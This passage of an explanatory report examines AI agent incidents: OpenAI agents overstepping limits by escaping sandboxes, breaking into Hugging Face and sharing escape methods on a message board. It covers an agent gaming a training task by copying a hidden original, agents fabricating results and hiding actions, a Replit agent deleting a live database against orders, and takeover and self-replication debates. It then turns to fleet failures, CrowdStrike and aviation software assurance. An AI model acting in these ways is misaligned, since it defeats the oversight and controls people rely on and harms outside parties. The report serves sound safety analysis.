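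OpenAI's response was slow even though its monitoring had worked at least once. The tests stopped 22 days after the alert of 27 June. Even on 19 July, five and a half hours passed between that day's alert and the first attempt to stop them. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. That rule alone might not have helped in June, because the responders knew the activity was real and judged it acceptable. They also needed a rule about which kinds of behaviour require a halt. OpenAI says it is writing one that will cover attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents.

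The missing safeguards are easier to defend. A developer needs to know what a model can do before deciding whom to sell it to, and it can't find out while a filter blocks the model's attempts. But in OpenAI's later experiments, giving the models the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products reduced their tendency to break into other systems by a factor of more than 100. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These are OpenAI's own preliminary results, from experiments it ran when it already knew what to look for. If testing requires weaker safeguards on the model, the sandbox has to be stronger than usual, but this one shared a service with much of OpenAI's other research.

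The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

### What a checklist would miss

An auditor with a conventional checklist might have approved OpenAI's setup, which had a sandbox, restricted internet access, an internal source of software packages and a tool that monitored for intrusions. Such a checklist covers whether a limit exists, but usually not what a program will do when it reaches one, because an ordinary program that can't open a connection reports an error and stops.

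An agent that can't complete a task as intended may try something else. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and no model had solved 198 of them in OpenAI's tests. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer it let them work. Here, ordinary test maintenance problems, such as a missing file or an impossible question, made a break-in more likely. Developers could reduce this risk by checking that agents can complete each task with the tools allowed, and by giving them credit for reporting that a task can't be done.

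The number of agents matters as well. Suppose each agent has only a 0.1% chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. With 1,200 agents working independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,200 ≈ 70%

The same formula applies to repeated prompt injections. On average only about one agent would get out, but if that agent can post its method on a message board, the other 1,199 can use it too. A review that tests one agent at a time would miss this risk.

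Training can also make the problem worse between reviews. In one case OpenAI found, an agent was supposed to recreate a program without access to the original. It got into where OpenAI kept the original, copied it and received full marks, so training reinforced the behaviour. Probing of this kind increased during one of the training runs behind the research model. A sandbox that contained an earlier version of a model may therefore fail to contain a later one, even if the sandbox hasn't changed.

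Finally, the agents could reach some of the controls. The 956 secrets included credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool, so one intruder could get at both the system and its monitor. A checklist that counts monitoring as a separate protection won't show this. OpenAI now plans two independent layers of network isolation for risky work, so that agents that get past one still have to get past the other.

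Some of this is familiar to researchers who study computer viruses. They assume that the program they are studying will try to escape, so they run it on machines with no connection to anything valuable. OpenAI had treated its agents more like ordinary research software, which needs packages and shared services to be useful.

### Incidents at other developers

AI agents had broken out of tests before the Hugging Face incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes an assessment METR published in May 2026 of internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Some had escaped from sandboxes, and others had invented results or tried to hide what they had done. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation of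 the worst cases.

Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found that Claude models had three times reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to real organisations. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, by a manager at the security company Forescout, compares these incidents with OpenAI's. It distinguishes cases where models exploited flaws to get past their isolation from cases where the developer had told them they were in a simulation but a configuration error let them reach the real internet.

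A model in the second situation may follow its instructions exactly and still attack a real company. Training it to respect boundaries won't reliably prevent this, because the model has been told the target isn't real. Blocking the connection would prevent it, and a tester can check the block before the model runs.

### Deleted databases

Coding agents have caused similar trouble in everyday work, outside security tests. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of an app that the investor Jason Lemkin was building with it, although he had told it not to change anything. Lemkin later recovered the data, and Replit said it would keep development databases separate from live ones. In 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of the company PocketOS.

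Neither case required an agent to discover an unknown flaw, because an agent whose credential permits deletion can delete data with one wrong command. Lemkin's instruction was a rule in words, and it had the same weakness as the confidentiality rules that Rahman and Kim tested. Database administrators have long guarded against mistakes by hurried employees by giving them a copy to experiment on and requiring a second approval to delete live data. Those measures work equally well on agents, as do backups that the agent's credential can't delete.

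### Repairs that needed repairing

OpenAI's first round of repairs soon failed. On 20 September an agent in a training run got out of its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. It kept running for 2.5 hours, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. California alleges that OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes but had no automatic stop for the run, which continued until human reviewers stepped in. If so, detection had improved greatly since July, but the 30-minute rule still depended on people acting on it. OpenAI then paused training for a second time, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

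In November, *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) described another internal OpenAI model that had tried to get around its network limits when an approved connection failed.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the first state to do so over these attacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but publicly reported only 27 cases. IBTimes UK cautions that the larger figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. A brief connection to a forbidden website and a break-in at Hugging Face could each count as one loss of control, so the total is a poor measure of harm.

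OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had found, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The company also pointed to its technical report, the independent investigation and its stronger safeguards. It has a point about other developers, but their incidents don't explain why its staff let the June test continue.

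### Is established security practice enough?

Security specialists and AI developers have drawn very different conclusions from these incidents. Matt Hartman, a former CISA official, argues that companies can manage the risk by monitoring agents, restricting their permissions and detecting unusual behaviour (Johnson 2026, *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*). He accepts that these controls will reduce speed and capability somewhat, as security controls usually do. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne takes the hacks seriously but objects to the argument that an AI able to hack anything could therefore control everything and kill everyone. He thinks such arguments distract companies from strengthening their systems.

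On the other side, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 12 September that containment might soon fail on a much larger scale. His essay warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He thought it could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that the July incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with incidents six months earlier. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is less specific. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes him as saying that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much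 longer. (Alignment means making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend.)

Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in his newsletter that Amodei's botnet scenario was not a credible warning, because Amodei hadn't explained how the agents would break into so many computers or how the botnet would survive attempts to remove it and escape the police. MK's *Эксперты оценили способность ИИ действительно уничтожить человечество* (2026) ("Experts assess AI's ability to really destroy humanity"), a Russian summary of a Guardian article, adds further objections. Alan Woodward, a professor at the University of Surrey, argues that the internet is too varied for one botnet to persist everywhere, and that traffic tends to route around damage. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that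 Anthropic's Mythos model could attack only small, poorly defended systems on its own. Hugging Face was a bigger target, but Niels Rogge, an engineer there, attributes the break-in to poor human oversight and to enormous computing power that only OpenAI had.

Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, sees no chance of one of the best models copying itself onto ordinary computers and running there, because these models need specialised machines that exist almost only in data centres.

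Anthropic answered part of this in October with experiments on models of up to 30 billion parameters, which need much less hardware. The models could carry out many of the steps needed to copy themselves to other machines, and they spread across a simplified test network, but they struggled to complete the whole process reliably. Anthropic estimated that such models might manage it by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Martin called the work interesting but saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the possibility worth considering and said nobody yet knew how likely it was.

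The October experiments weaken Tait's argument but don't refute it. A small model may spread where a large one can't, but it is also worse at breaking into well-defended systems, and a simplified network has no defenders trying to remove the model. Woodward's and Martin's objections about persistence therefore still apply. Both sides also have interests in the dispute. Anthropic gains attention from dramatic claims about its field, while Guerrero-Saade and Hartman work for companies that sell conventional security.

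Hartman's case is stronger for the July attack on Hugging Face than for future attacks. Separate credentials, a halt on 27 June or a properly isolated network would each have made the July attack much less likely. But the agents also found flaws in the package service that its own developer didn't know about, and installing updates promptly doesn't protect against those. The remaining protection is to give agents fewer connections, which makes them less useful for the long, complicated jobs their developers are training them to do. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, takes a middle position in the NCSC's statement on the test incidents. He considers established security practice essential but says that detecting incidents after they happen won't be enough.

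Outsiders can't settle much of this, because the companies that build the newest models own the evidence about what those models do in testing. In November OpenAI began a pilot that lets METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations examine its experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. According to Inc. Russia, Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can still withhold material to protect security or intellectual property.

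## Stalled robotaxis and the CrowdStrike update: many machines failing at once

OpenAI's agents spread their methods by leaving messages for one another, but machines can also fail together without communicating, because they run the same software or rely on the same support staff. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, stopped at darkened junctions and in traffic lanes across the city.

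Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes request confirmation from a remote operator before moving. With so many signals out at once, requests arrived faster than operators could answer them, and the cars waited in place. Wang's *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (2026) reports that city officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more. Some accounts report this as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but one car could have stopped several times.

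At least three of the cars got in the way of emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that one of the city's 911 dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold to Waymo's hotline for emergency crews. More than 60 cars had to wait for someone to come and move them, and in two cases emergency crews did so. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing a jam like that may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the company's system handles each car separately.

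Waymo eventually suspended the service and directed its cars to pull over and park. The mayor had demanded this in a message to one of Waymo's chief executives after struggling to reach the company, according to the Ukrainian technology site GSMinfo's summary of a Fast Company investigation. Waymo didn't mention the demand in its own account.

### Why the requests piled up

In March 2026 Waymo said it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the US, or one for every 43 cars. That can be enough if the cars need help at different times.

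Suppose ten operators can each answer one request a minute. If nine requests arrive each minute, no car waits long. If a power cut raises that to 15, the queue grows by five cars a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are standing in the road, and the last one will wait half an hour.

Waymo had introduced the requests as a precaution in its early days and says they worked well in smaller power cuts. The stalled cars hadn't broken down. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that such vehicles are generally programmed to stop when they are unsure. This rule is sensible for one car on an ordinary day, but hundreds of cars following it on the same evening can block much of a city's road network.

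Waymo has since updated the whole fleet with information about regional power cuts so that the cars can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out with less hesitation. It also says it has changed its emergency procedures and can bring in more staff during a major incident. At a hearing in March, its representatives wouldn't say how many staff it had added or commit to connecting the cars to the city's "avoid the area" alerts, which could have kept them away from the fires.

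A California law was due to require, from July 2026, that emergency crews be able to reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds. This should help dispatchers get through, but San Francisco's fire department says remote operators sometimes can't move a stalled vehicle even after they answer.

### One car a day, or a thousand at once

Average failure rates can hide this kind of risk. Take a fleet of 1,000 cars. In the first case, each car has a 0.001 chance of failing on a given day, independently of the others. In the second, the cars never fail individually, but a shared fault has a 0.001 chance of stopping all of them. The expected number of failures per day is the same:

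1,000 cars × 0.001 = 1 (independent failures)

0.001 × 1,000 cars = 1 (shared fault)

| On a given day | Independent failures | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of cars that stop | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none stops | 36.8% | 99.9% |
| Chance that more than ten stop | about 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all 1,000 stop | 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 1,000 |

If the city's tow trucks can clear ten cars a day, the first fleet is a minor nuisance. The second will overwhelm the trucks about once every three years, and when that happens, an ambulance that could have driven around one stalled car may find every route blocked.

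The second fleet will also look safer most of the time. Its chance of getting through a year without a stoppage is 0.999^365, or about 69%, so a clean first year is weak evidence that no shared fault exists. Waymo says its cars have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in San Francisco. Even if that is right, the figure leaves out cars that block an ambulance without crashing.

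Real fleets have both kinds of failure, and a shared fault does not necessarily stop every car. In San Francisco, many cars kept crossing intersections where the traffic lights were out, while others waited.

### Wuhan and later stoppages

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, part of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stalled in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure" and said nobody was hurt, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stalled. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step into heavy traffic and called the police.

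The authorities stopped issuing new robotaxi licences in April and ordered a safety review of the whole industry, so one company's fault also held up its competitors. The review ended in late June. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported in July that neither Baidu nor the government had published the cause. On 3 August the Chinese news site Ifeng reported that Apollo Go was taking passengers again in three districts of the city.

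A proposed national standard in China addresses the weakness seen in San Francisco. It would require a self-driving system to handle the situation with its own equipment when communications are unreliable or remote help fails, according to a commentary published by Ifeng in July. For example, a car would have to be able to leave a traffic lane without waiting for an operator. The standard would help less when a car makes the wrong decision with high confidence.

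Several Waymo cars can make the same wrong decision too. On 5 November 2026, three of them drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. Six days later, the state banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said there had been no injuries or collisions in the construction zones, and it suspended freeway rides in every city where it offered them. Cars with the same software are more likely than human drivers to repeat each other's mistakes, because a human driver may notice when the driver ahead has misread a row of cones.

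### What an attacker could add

None of these stoppages is known to have involved an attacker. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo was able to direct its cars there to pull over. An intruder who gained control of the system that sends such instructions could presumably misuse it against many cars at once, without having to hack each car or put stickers on signs.

A rare, accidental shared fault will probably occur on an ordinary day, but an attacker could wait for a large fire or the evening rush. They might also choose the place, such as the roads around a hospital, and block the remote operators' access to slow recovery.

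Some protections would help against both attackers and mistakes. The company could require two people to approve any instruction to the whole fleet, and it could program the cars never to stop on a railway crossing, even if the control centre instructs them to. A limit on how many cars can receive an instruction each minute would give staff time to notice an error. But the limit would also slow a legitimate order to clear the streets, like the one in December, so the company would need a faster, especially well-protected procedure for emergencies.

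### CrowdStrike's missing value

A much larger shared failure happened on 19 July 2024, with no attacker and no fault in an AI model. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows devices (The Hacker News, 2024). The usual estimate is about 8.5 million. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments because both depended on computers running the same security product.

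The product, Falcon, monitors a computer for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike regularly sends it small files of patterns, which Falcon compares with values it has collected from the computer. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that in February 2024 the company introduced a type of pattern with 21 fields. By mistake, the code that collected the values supplied only 20.

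For months this caused no trouble because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never had to read the missing value. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a pattern that required a specific value in that field. Falcon tried to read a 21st entry in a list of 20, reached invalid memory, and crashed. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, so the whole computer crashed with it.

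CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases for the new type of pattern all used wildcards in the last field, as did the patterns it released in March and April. The program that checked each file before release was written on the assumption that Falcon would receive all 21 values. In its preliminary review, CrowdStrike cited the earlier tests, its trust in the checking program and the previous successful releases as reasons for sending out the file. Waymo's experience with smaller power cuts had been misleading in much the same way, since it also didn't include the conditions that caused the failure.

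### Staged release and rollback

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon software in stages, beginning with its own computers, but it didn't do this for the pattern files, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The company classed them as configuration data instead of code, although configuration files can also crash a computer.

After the outage, CrowdStrike extended staged release to these files. A new file first goes to a small test group, known as a canary. If nothing goes wrong, the company sends it to larger and larger groups, waiting to collect data after each one, until everyone has it. If a problem appears, the company stops the release and rolls the affected computers back to the previous version. If the July file had first gone to only 1% of computers, it would have crashed about 85,000 instead of 8.5 million.

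Rollback alone would have been much less useful, because a crashed computer may be unable to download the correction. Ten days after the outage, about 99% of the Windows sensors were online again. CrowdStrike also added a check that stops Falcon from reading past the end of the list, and it now lets customers decide when and where to install new pattern files. A hospital can, for example, update its office computers a day before those in the emergency department.

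Differences between operating systems also limited the damage. Computers running Linux or macOS didn't use the faulty file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*.

### How far this works for AI models

Staged release works well for catching a fault like CrowdStrike's, which crashes a computer soon after the update arrives. A first group of ten computers would probably have revealed it. A change in a model's behaviour may appear much less often, so a group that small could miss it.

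Suppose an update makes a model do something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, and the first group of customers gives it 1,000 tasks. The chance of the problem occurring in that group is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 10%. If the developer then releases the update to everyone and the model handles a million tasks a day, about 100 of them will go wrong every day. Even when the problem does occur in the first group, somebody has to recognise it, and a summary that leaves out an important warning is harder to spot than a crash.

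Better testing helps less with language models than it did for CrowdStrike, which could list every field in a pattern and test each one with a specific value. Developers can test only a tiny sample of what users might type into a language model, because even a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ ten-word sequences.

Robotaxis also have trouble with rare conditions, such as floods. In May 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, and issued a software update to fix the problem. Another Waymo later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reported that Waymo paused service in five cities that month because of floods. On 18 November it paused service again in the Bay Area,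 where robotaxis had blocked traffic at flooded spots.

The published accounts don't explain why the update fell short. But a staged release in dry weather couldn't have revealed a weakness in floods, however long the company waited between groups. Developers have to create such conditions in simulation or on a closed track before they release an update, and they can only test the conditions they think of.

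Rollback is in one way easier for AI. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep the previous weights and switch back to them without its customers having to repair anything. But switching back doesn't reverse payments an agent has already made or remove false notes it has saved. Rollback wouldn't have helped in San Francisco either, because the confirmation requests dated from Waymo's early days and there was no recent change to undo.

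If hundreds of companies build their products on the same model, a faulty update or an ordinary outage can affect all of them on the same day. Providers could follow CrowdStrike and let customers choose when to move to a new version. That would give customers time to test it on their own work, but it wouldn't protect them from an outage.

A second AI provider might keep a customer's product running when the first fails. If each provider is unavailable 0.1% of the time, and the two fail independently, both will be unavailable at once 0.0001% of the time, or about 32 seconds a year. The failures would not be independent if both providers rent servers from the same cloud company, or if everyone switches to the second provider at once and overloads it, as the cars overloaded Waymo's operators. The customer also has to test its product with both models, since they may respond differently to the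 same instructions.

Customers may not know what they depend on. A hospital and its ambulance service could buy software from different suppliers without realising that both products send requests to the same model. They can check this only if their suppliers tell them which provider runs the model and where.

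## Aircraft and medical software: evidence required before use

An aircraft maker has to account for any software that could affect a flight before it can sell the plane, whereas a hospital may not know which AI model its software depends on. Most aircraft makers do this with DO-178C, a 2011 standard for aircraft software. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, accepts it as one way, but not the only way, to show that software is fit to fly. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), an applicant who chooses DO-178C should meet every objective that applies to the software.

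The number of objectives depends on the harm a failure could cause. Engineers list the ways each aircraft system could fail and work out the worst effect of each failure. For example, a fault in the flight controls could kill everyone on board, while a blank entertainment screen would only annoy passengers. The worst effect determines the software's level, from E (least severe) to A (most severe). In the table, the limits on how often a failure may happen come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), and the last two columns give the number of DO-178C objectives.

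| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour, roughly | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | None on safety | None | 0 | 0 |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 26 | 2 |
| C | Major: discomfort, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | 5 |
| B | Hazardous: a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | 69 | 18 |
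| A | Catastrophic: several deaths, usually with loss of the plane | 1 in 1 billion | 71 | 30 |

### From a requirement to a test

Thrust reversers redirect an engine's thrust forwards to slow a plane after landing. Suppose a requirement says that a reverser may deploy only when the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever. The code might be:

```
if wheels_on_ground and lever_pulled:
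    deploy_reverser()
```

Under DO-178C, the developer records which requirement each part of the code implements and which tests check it. A reviewer can follow these links in both directions to find requirements that nobody implemented and code that implements no requirement.

The developer also measures structural coverage, or how much of the code the tests ran. LDRA's *DO-178C Structural Coverage Analysis*, a guide by a company that sells testing tools, describes three measures. Statement coverage means the tests ran every line at least once. Decision coverage means every decision came out both true and false. Level A software also needs modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

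If the programmer typed "or" instead of "and", the faulty code would still pass two tests that together achieve decision coverage. In one, the wheels are on the ground and the lever is pulled, so the reverser deploys. In the other, the wheels are off the ground and the lever is not pulled, so the reverser stays shut. MC/DC requires a test with the lever pulled in the air, which would reveal the mistake because the reverser would deploy. It also requires a test with the wheels down and the lever untouched, but it doesn't need the test with neither condition met, so three tests are enough.

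Many developers consider modified condition/decision coverage difficult and exorbitantly expensive to achieve, according to a survey described by Hayhurst and Veerhusen in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*. Engineers who tried it on the control software of a small satellite, HETE-2, spent about 40% of their testing time on it but found errors that a weaker measure would have missed.

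For the objectives in the table's last column, someone other than the person who did the work must check it. A developer who changes approved software must analyse what the change could affect and repeat the relevant checks.

### A separate process for attackers

DO-178C deals with mistakes rather than deliberate attacks. Software can meet all 71 of its objectives and still admit an intruder if the requirements omit a check on who is connecting to a maintenance port. A second standard, DO-326A, therefore sets out a security process that runs alongside the safety work. The applicant maps the aircraft's connections to the outside, works out how someone could misuse each one, and rates the possible effect on the flight. They then add protections and gather evidence that these work, for example by having testers try to break in.

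The safety and security teams have to share their results, because an attack can cause several failures that would almost never coincide by accident. A probability limit such as one in a billion doesn't suit attacks, because an attacker picks the moment and can try again. European regulators accept ED-202A, the European equivalent of DO-326A, as a way to show that an aircraft is protected from attack. For cars, UN Regulation No. 155 has a similar purpose.

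### Where one in a billion comes from

The limit for catastrophic failures goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They wanted Concorde to do better than that tenth, which was one in 10 million. Because adding up every possible failure was impractical, they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic ones and divided the allowance equally:

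(1 in 10 million) ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion

The limit applies to each catastrophic failure condition, and the FAA stresses that it isn't a goal for the aircraft's overall accident rate. The FAA also stresses that meeting the limit isn't enough if experience suggests the failure can happen. With a few narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however rare that failure is.

Engineers usually meet the limit by combining parts. Suppose a main valve fails once in a million hours, and regular checks ensure that its backup is unavailable at most a thousandth of the time. If the two fail independently, the chance of losing both is at most 0.000001 × 0.001, or one in a billion per hour. Engineers can measure each part separately, so they don't have to observe a double failure.

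### Why testing can't show it for software

This approach works poorly for software, because two copies of a program contain the same bugs. Having separate teams write their own versions is only a limited help, because those versions can still fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 independently written versions of one program. On a million test inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

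The alternative is to test the whole program for long enough. If it fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing no failure in *T* hours is

P(no failure) = e^(−λ*T*)

A tester wants 95% confidence that λ is below one in a billion. That means testing for so long that a program failing exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of getting through without a failure:

*T* = −ln(0.05) ÷ 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3.0 billion hours

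That is about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running continuously would still need 342 years, and even that would not be enough if a single failure occurred.

Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the testing much. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from six programs whose failure rates other researchers had recorded while removing bugs. They estimated that, for a target of one failure per billion ten-hour flights, finding just the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

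Their result has an exception. A system that makes one decision a month would need only about 16 days of testing if testers could check each decision in a tenth of a second. The exception doesn't cover flight-control computers, which handle at least ten inputs a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, and that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that scientific evidence can justify only relatively modest levels of reliability.

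Regulators therefore apply the one-in-a-billion limit to the aircraft system and judge its software by how carefully the developer made it. The FAA reasons that nobody can test every state of a complex system, so the process should be more rigorous when a failure would be more severe. This is a compromise, because meeting 71 objectives is good evidence of careful work but doesn't demonstrate any particular failure rate.

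### Where learned models don't fit

Suppose a company wants to certify a neural network, a model that learns its behaviour from examples, to find the runway in a camera image. The aviation software standard DO-178C calls for requirements detailed enough to test. "Detect the runway" is too vague, because a reviewer can't use it to determine which of the countless possible images show a runway, for example in fog or under snow. Developers use learning for this job because nobody can write down the full rule.

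Code coverage also stops being informative for a neural network. The program that runs the network mostly multiplies and adds numbers in loops, so a single photo can make it execute nearly every line. Tests would reach almost complete coverage even if the weights were random and the network detected nothing. No requirement specifies what any one weight should be.

DO-178C requires developers to verify configuration files together with the code, a rule that would have helped with CrowdStrike's pattern files. Developers could treat the network's weights as a configuration file, but to verify them they would need to know which values are correct. Retraining the network on new photos may also change every weight while the code stays the same, so developers doing the usual analysis of what a change affects would have to conclude that it could affect everything.

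### Proving facts about a small network

Mathematics can replace much of the testing for some networks. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers calculated the right advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of about two gigabytes. A research version replaced the table with 45 small networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each network receives five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and gives one of five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

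In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, published Reluplex, a program that can prove statements about such networks. It relies on the fact that each unit in the network computes a weighted sum and outputs either that sum or zero, whichever is larger. For example, a network with one unit might output max(0, 2*x* − 1) for any *x* between 0 and 1. Testing individual inputs can't prove that the output never exceeds 1, because there are infinitely many of them, but checking two cases can. If *x* is at most 0.5, the output is 0. If *x* is larger, the output is 2*x* − 1, which is at most 1.

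Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units with two cases each, so there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations to check. Reluplex avoids most of this work by splitting a unit into cases only when necessary. It proved, for instance, that the networks it checked never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. It also found inputs that broke some of the other rules, and it ran out of time on a few.

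A proof of this kind is stronger evidence than any number of successful flights, but it covers only the rule that was written down. Rules are easy to state for ACAS Xu because its five inputs have physical meanings. The runway network's inputs are pixels, and nobody can define "every image that contains a runway" in terms of pixel brightness. Language models are also vastly larger than these networks, which makes proofs harder. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may also fail to hold on a real computer, which rounds numbers.

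### A simple monitor with the last word

Engineers can also leave the learned controller unproven and have a conventional program monitor it. This monitor checks a few measurements and switches control to a simple backup if the aircraft gets too close to danger. Only the monitor, the backup and the switching mechanism then need the strictest evidence.

The monitor has to act early enough. Suppose a drone must never fly below 150 metres and is descending at 20 metres a second. The backup takes one second to respond and then slows the descent by 5 metres a second, every second. The drone will lose

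20 × 1 + 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 60 metres

before it levels off, so the monitor must take over at 210 metres. An engineer can check that sum and test the monitor at many speeds without knowing anything about the network.

The method works only if ordinary code can measure the danger and the monitor has an action that is safe whenever it takes over. For a drone near the ground, climbing is usually safe, but perhaps not if another aircraft is just above. The learned controller is of little use if the monitor steps in too readily, and a monitor with a faulty altitude sensor may not step in when it should. CaMeL's policies limit a language model in a similar way, because code can check the recipient of an email, but there is no such simple check for whether medical advice is right.

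### Europe's proposed aviation rules for AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is trying to write rules that apply directly to learned models, and published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal is meant to prepare for AI that assists people or works in a team with them. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA chose to write new, technology-neutral requirements on matters such as transparency and human oversight instead of adapting existing regulations.

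The rules were still some way off in late 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular parts of aviation. EASA had planned it for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), but had not published it when Ryan wrote.

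EASA sorts AI into three levels. Level 1 AI assists a person, and level 2 AI cooperates with one. Level 3 is advanced automation, where the person may be far away or absent. The 2025 proposal covers levels 1 and 2. EASA has explored level 3 only in a concept paper. The latest version of that paper, from June 2026, also adds reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

It makes sense to use AI first as an adviser, because a pilot can reject bad advice. Ryan describes one such system, FOR-DEC AI, which helps a crew compare options in flight. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, says the pilot remains the decision-maker. That protects passengers only if the pilot notices when the advice is wrong. When applicants rely on the crew, the FAA expects the applicants to verify that pilots will recognise a warning and have time to act, but it doesn't consider it feasible to quantify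 the chance of human error. Regulators will need realistic trials, including some in which the AI gives confident but wrong advice after a long run of good advice.

### Medical devices: planning for change

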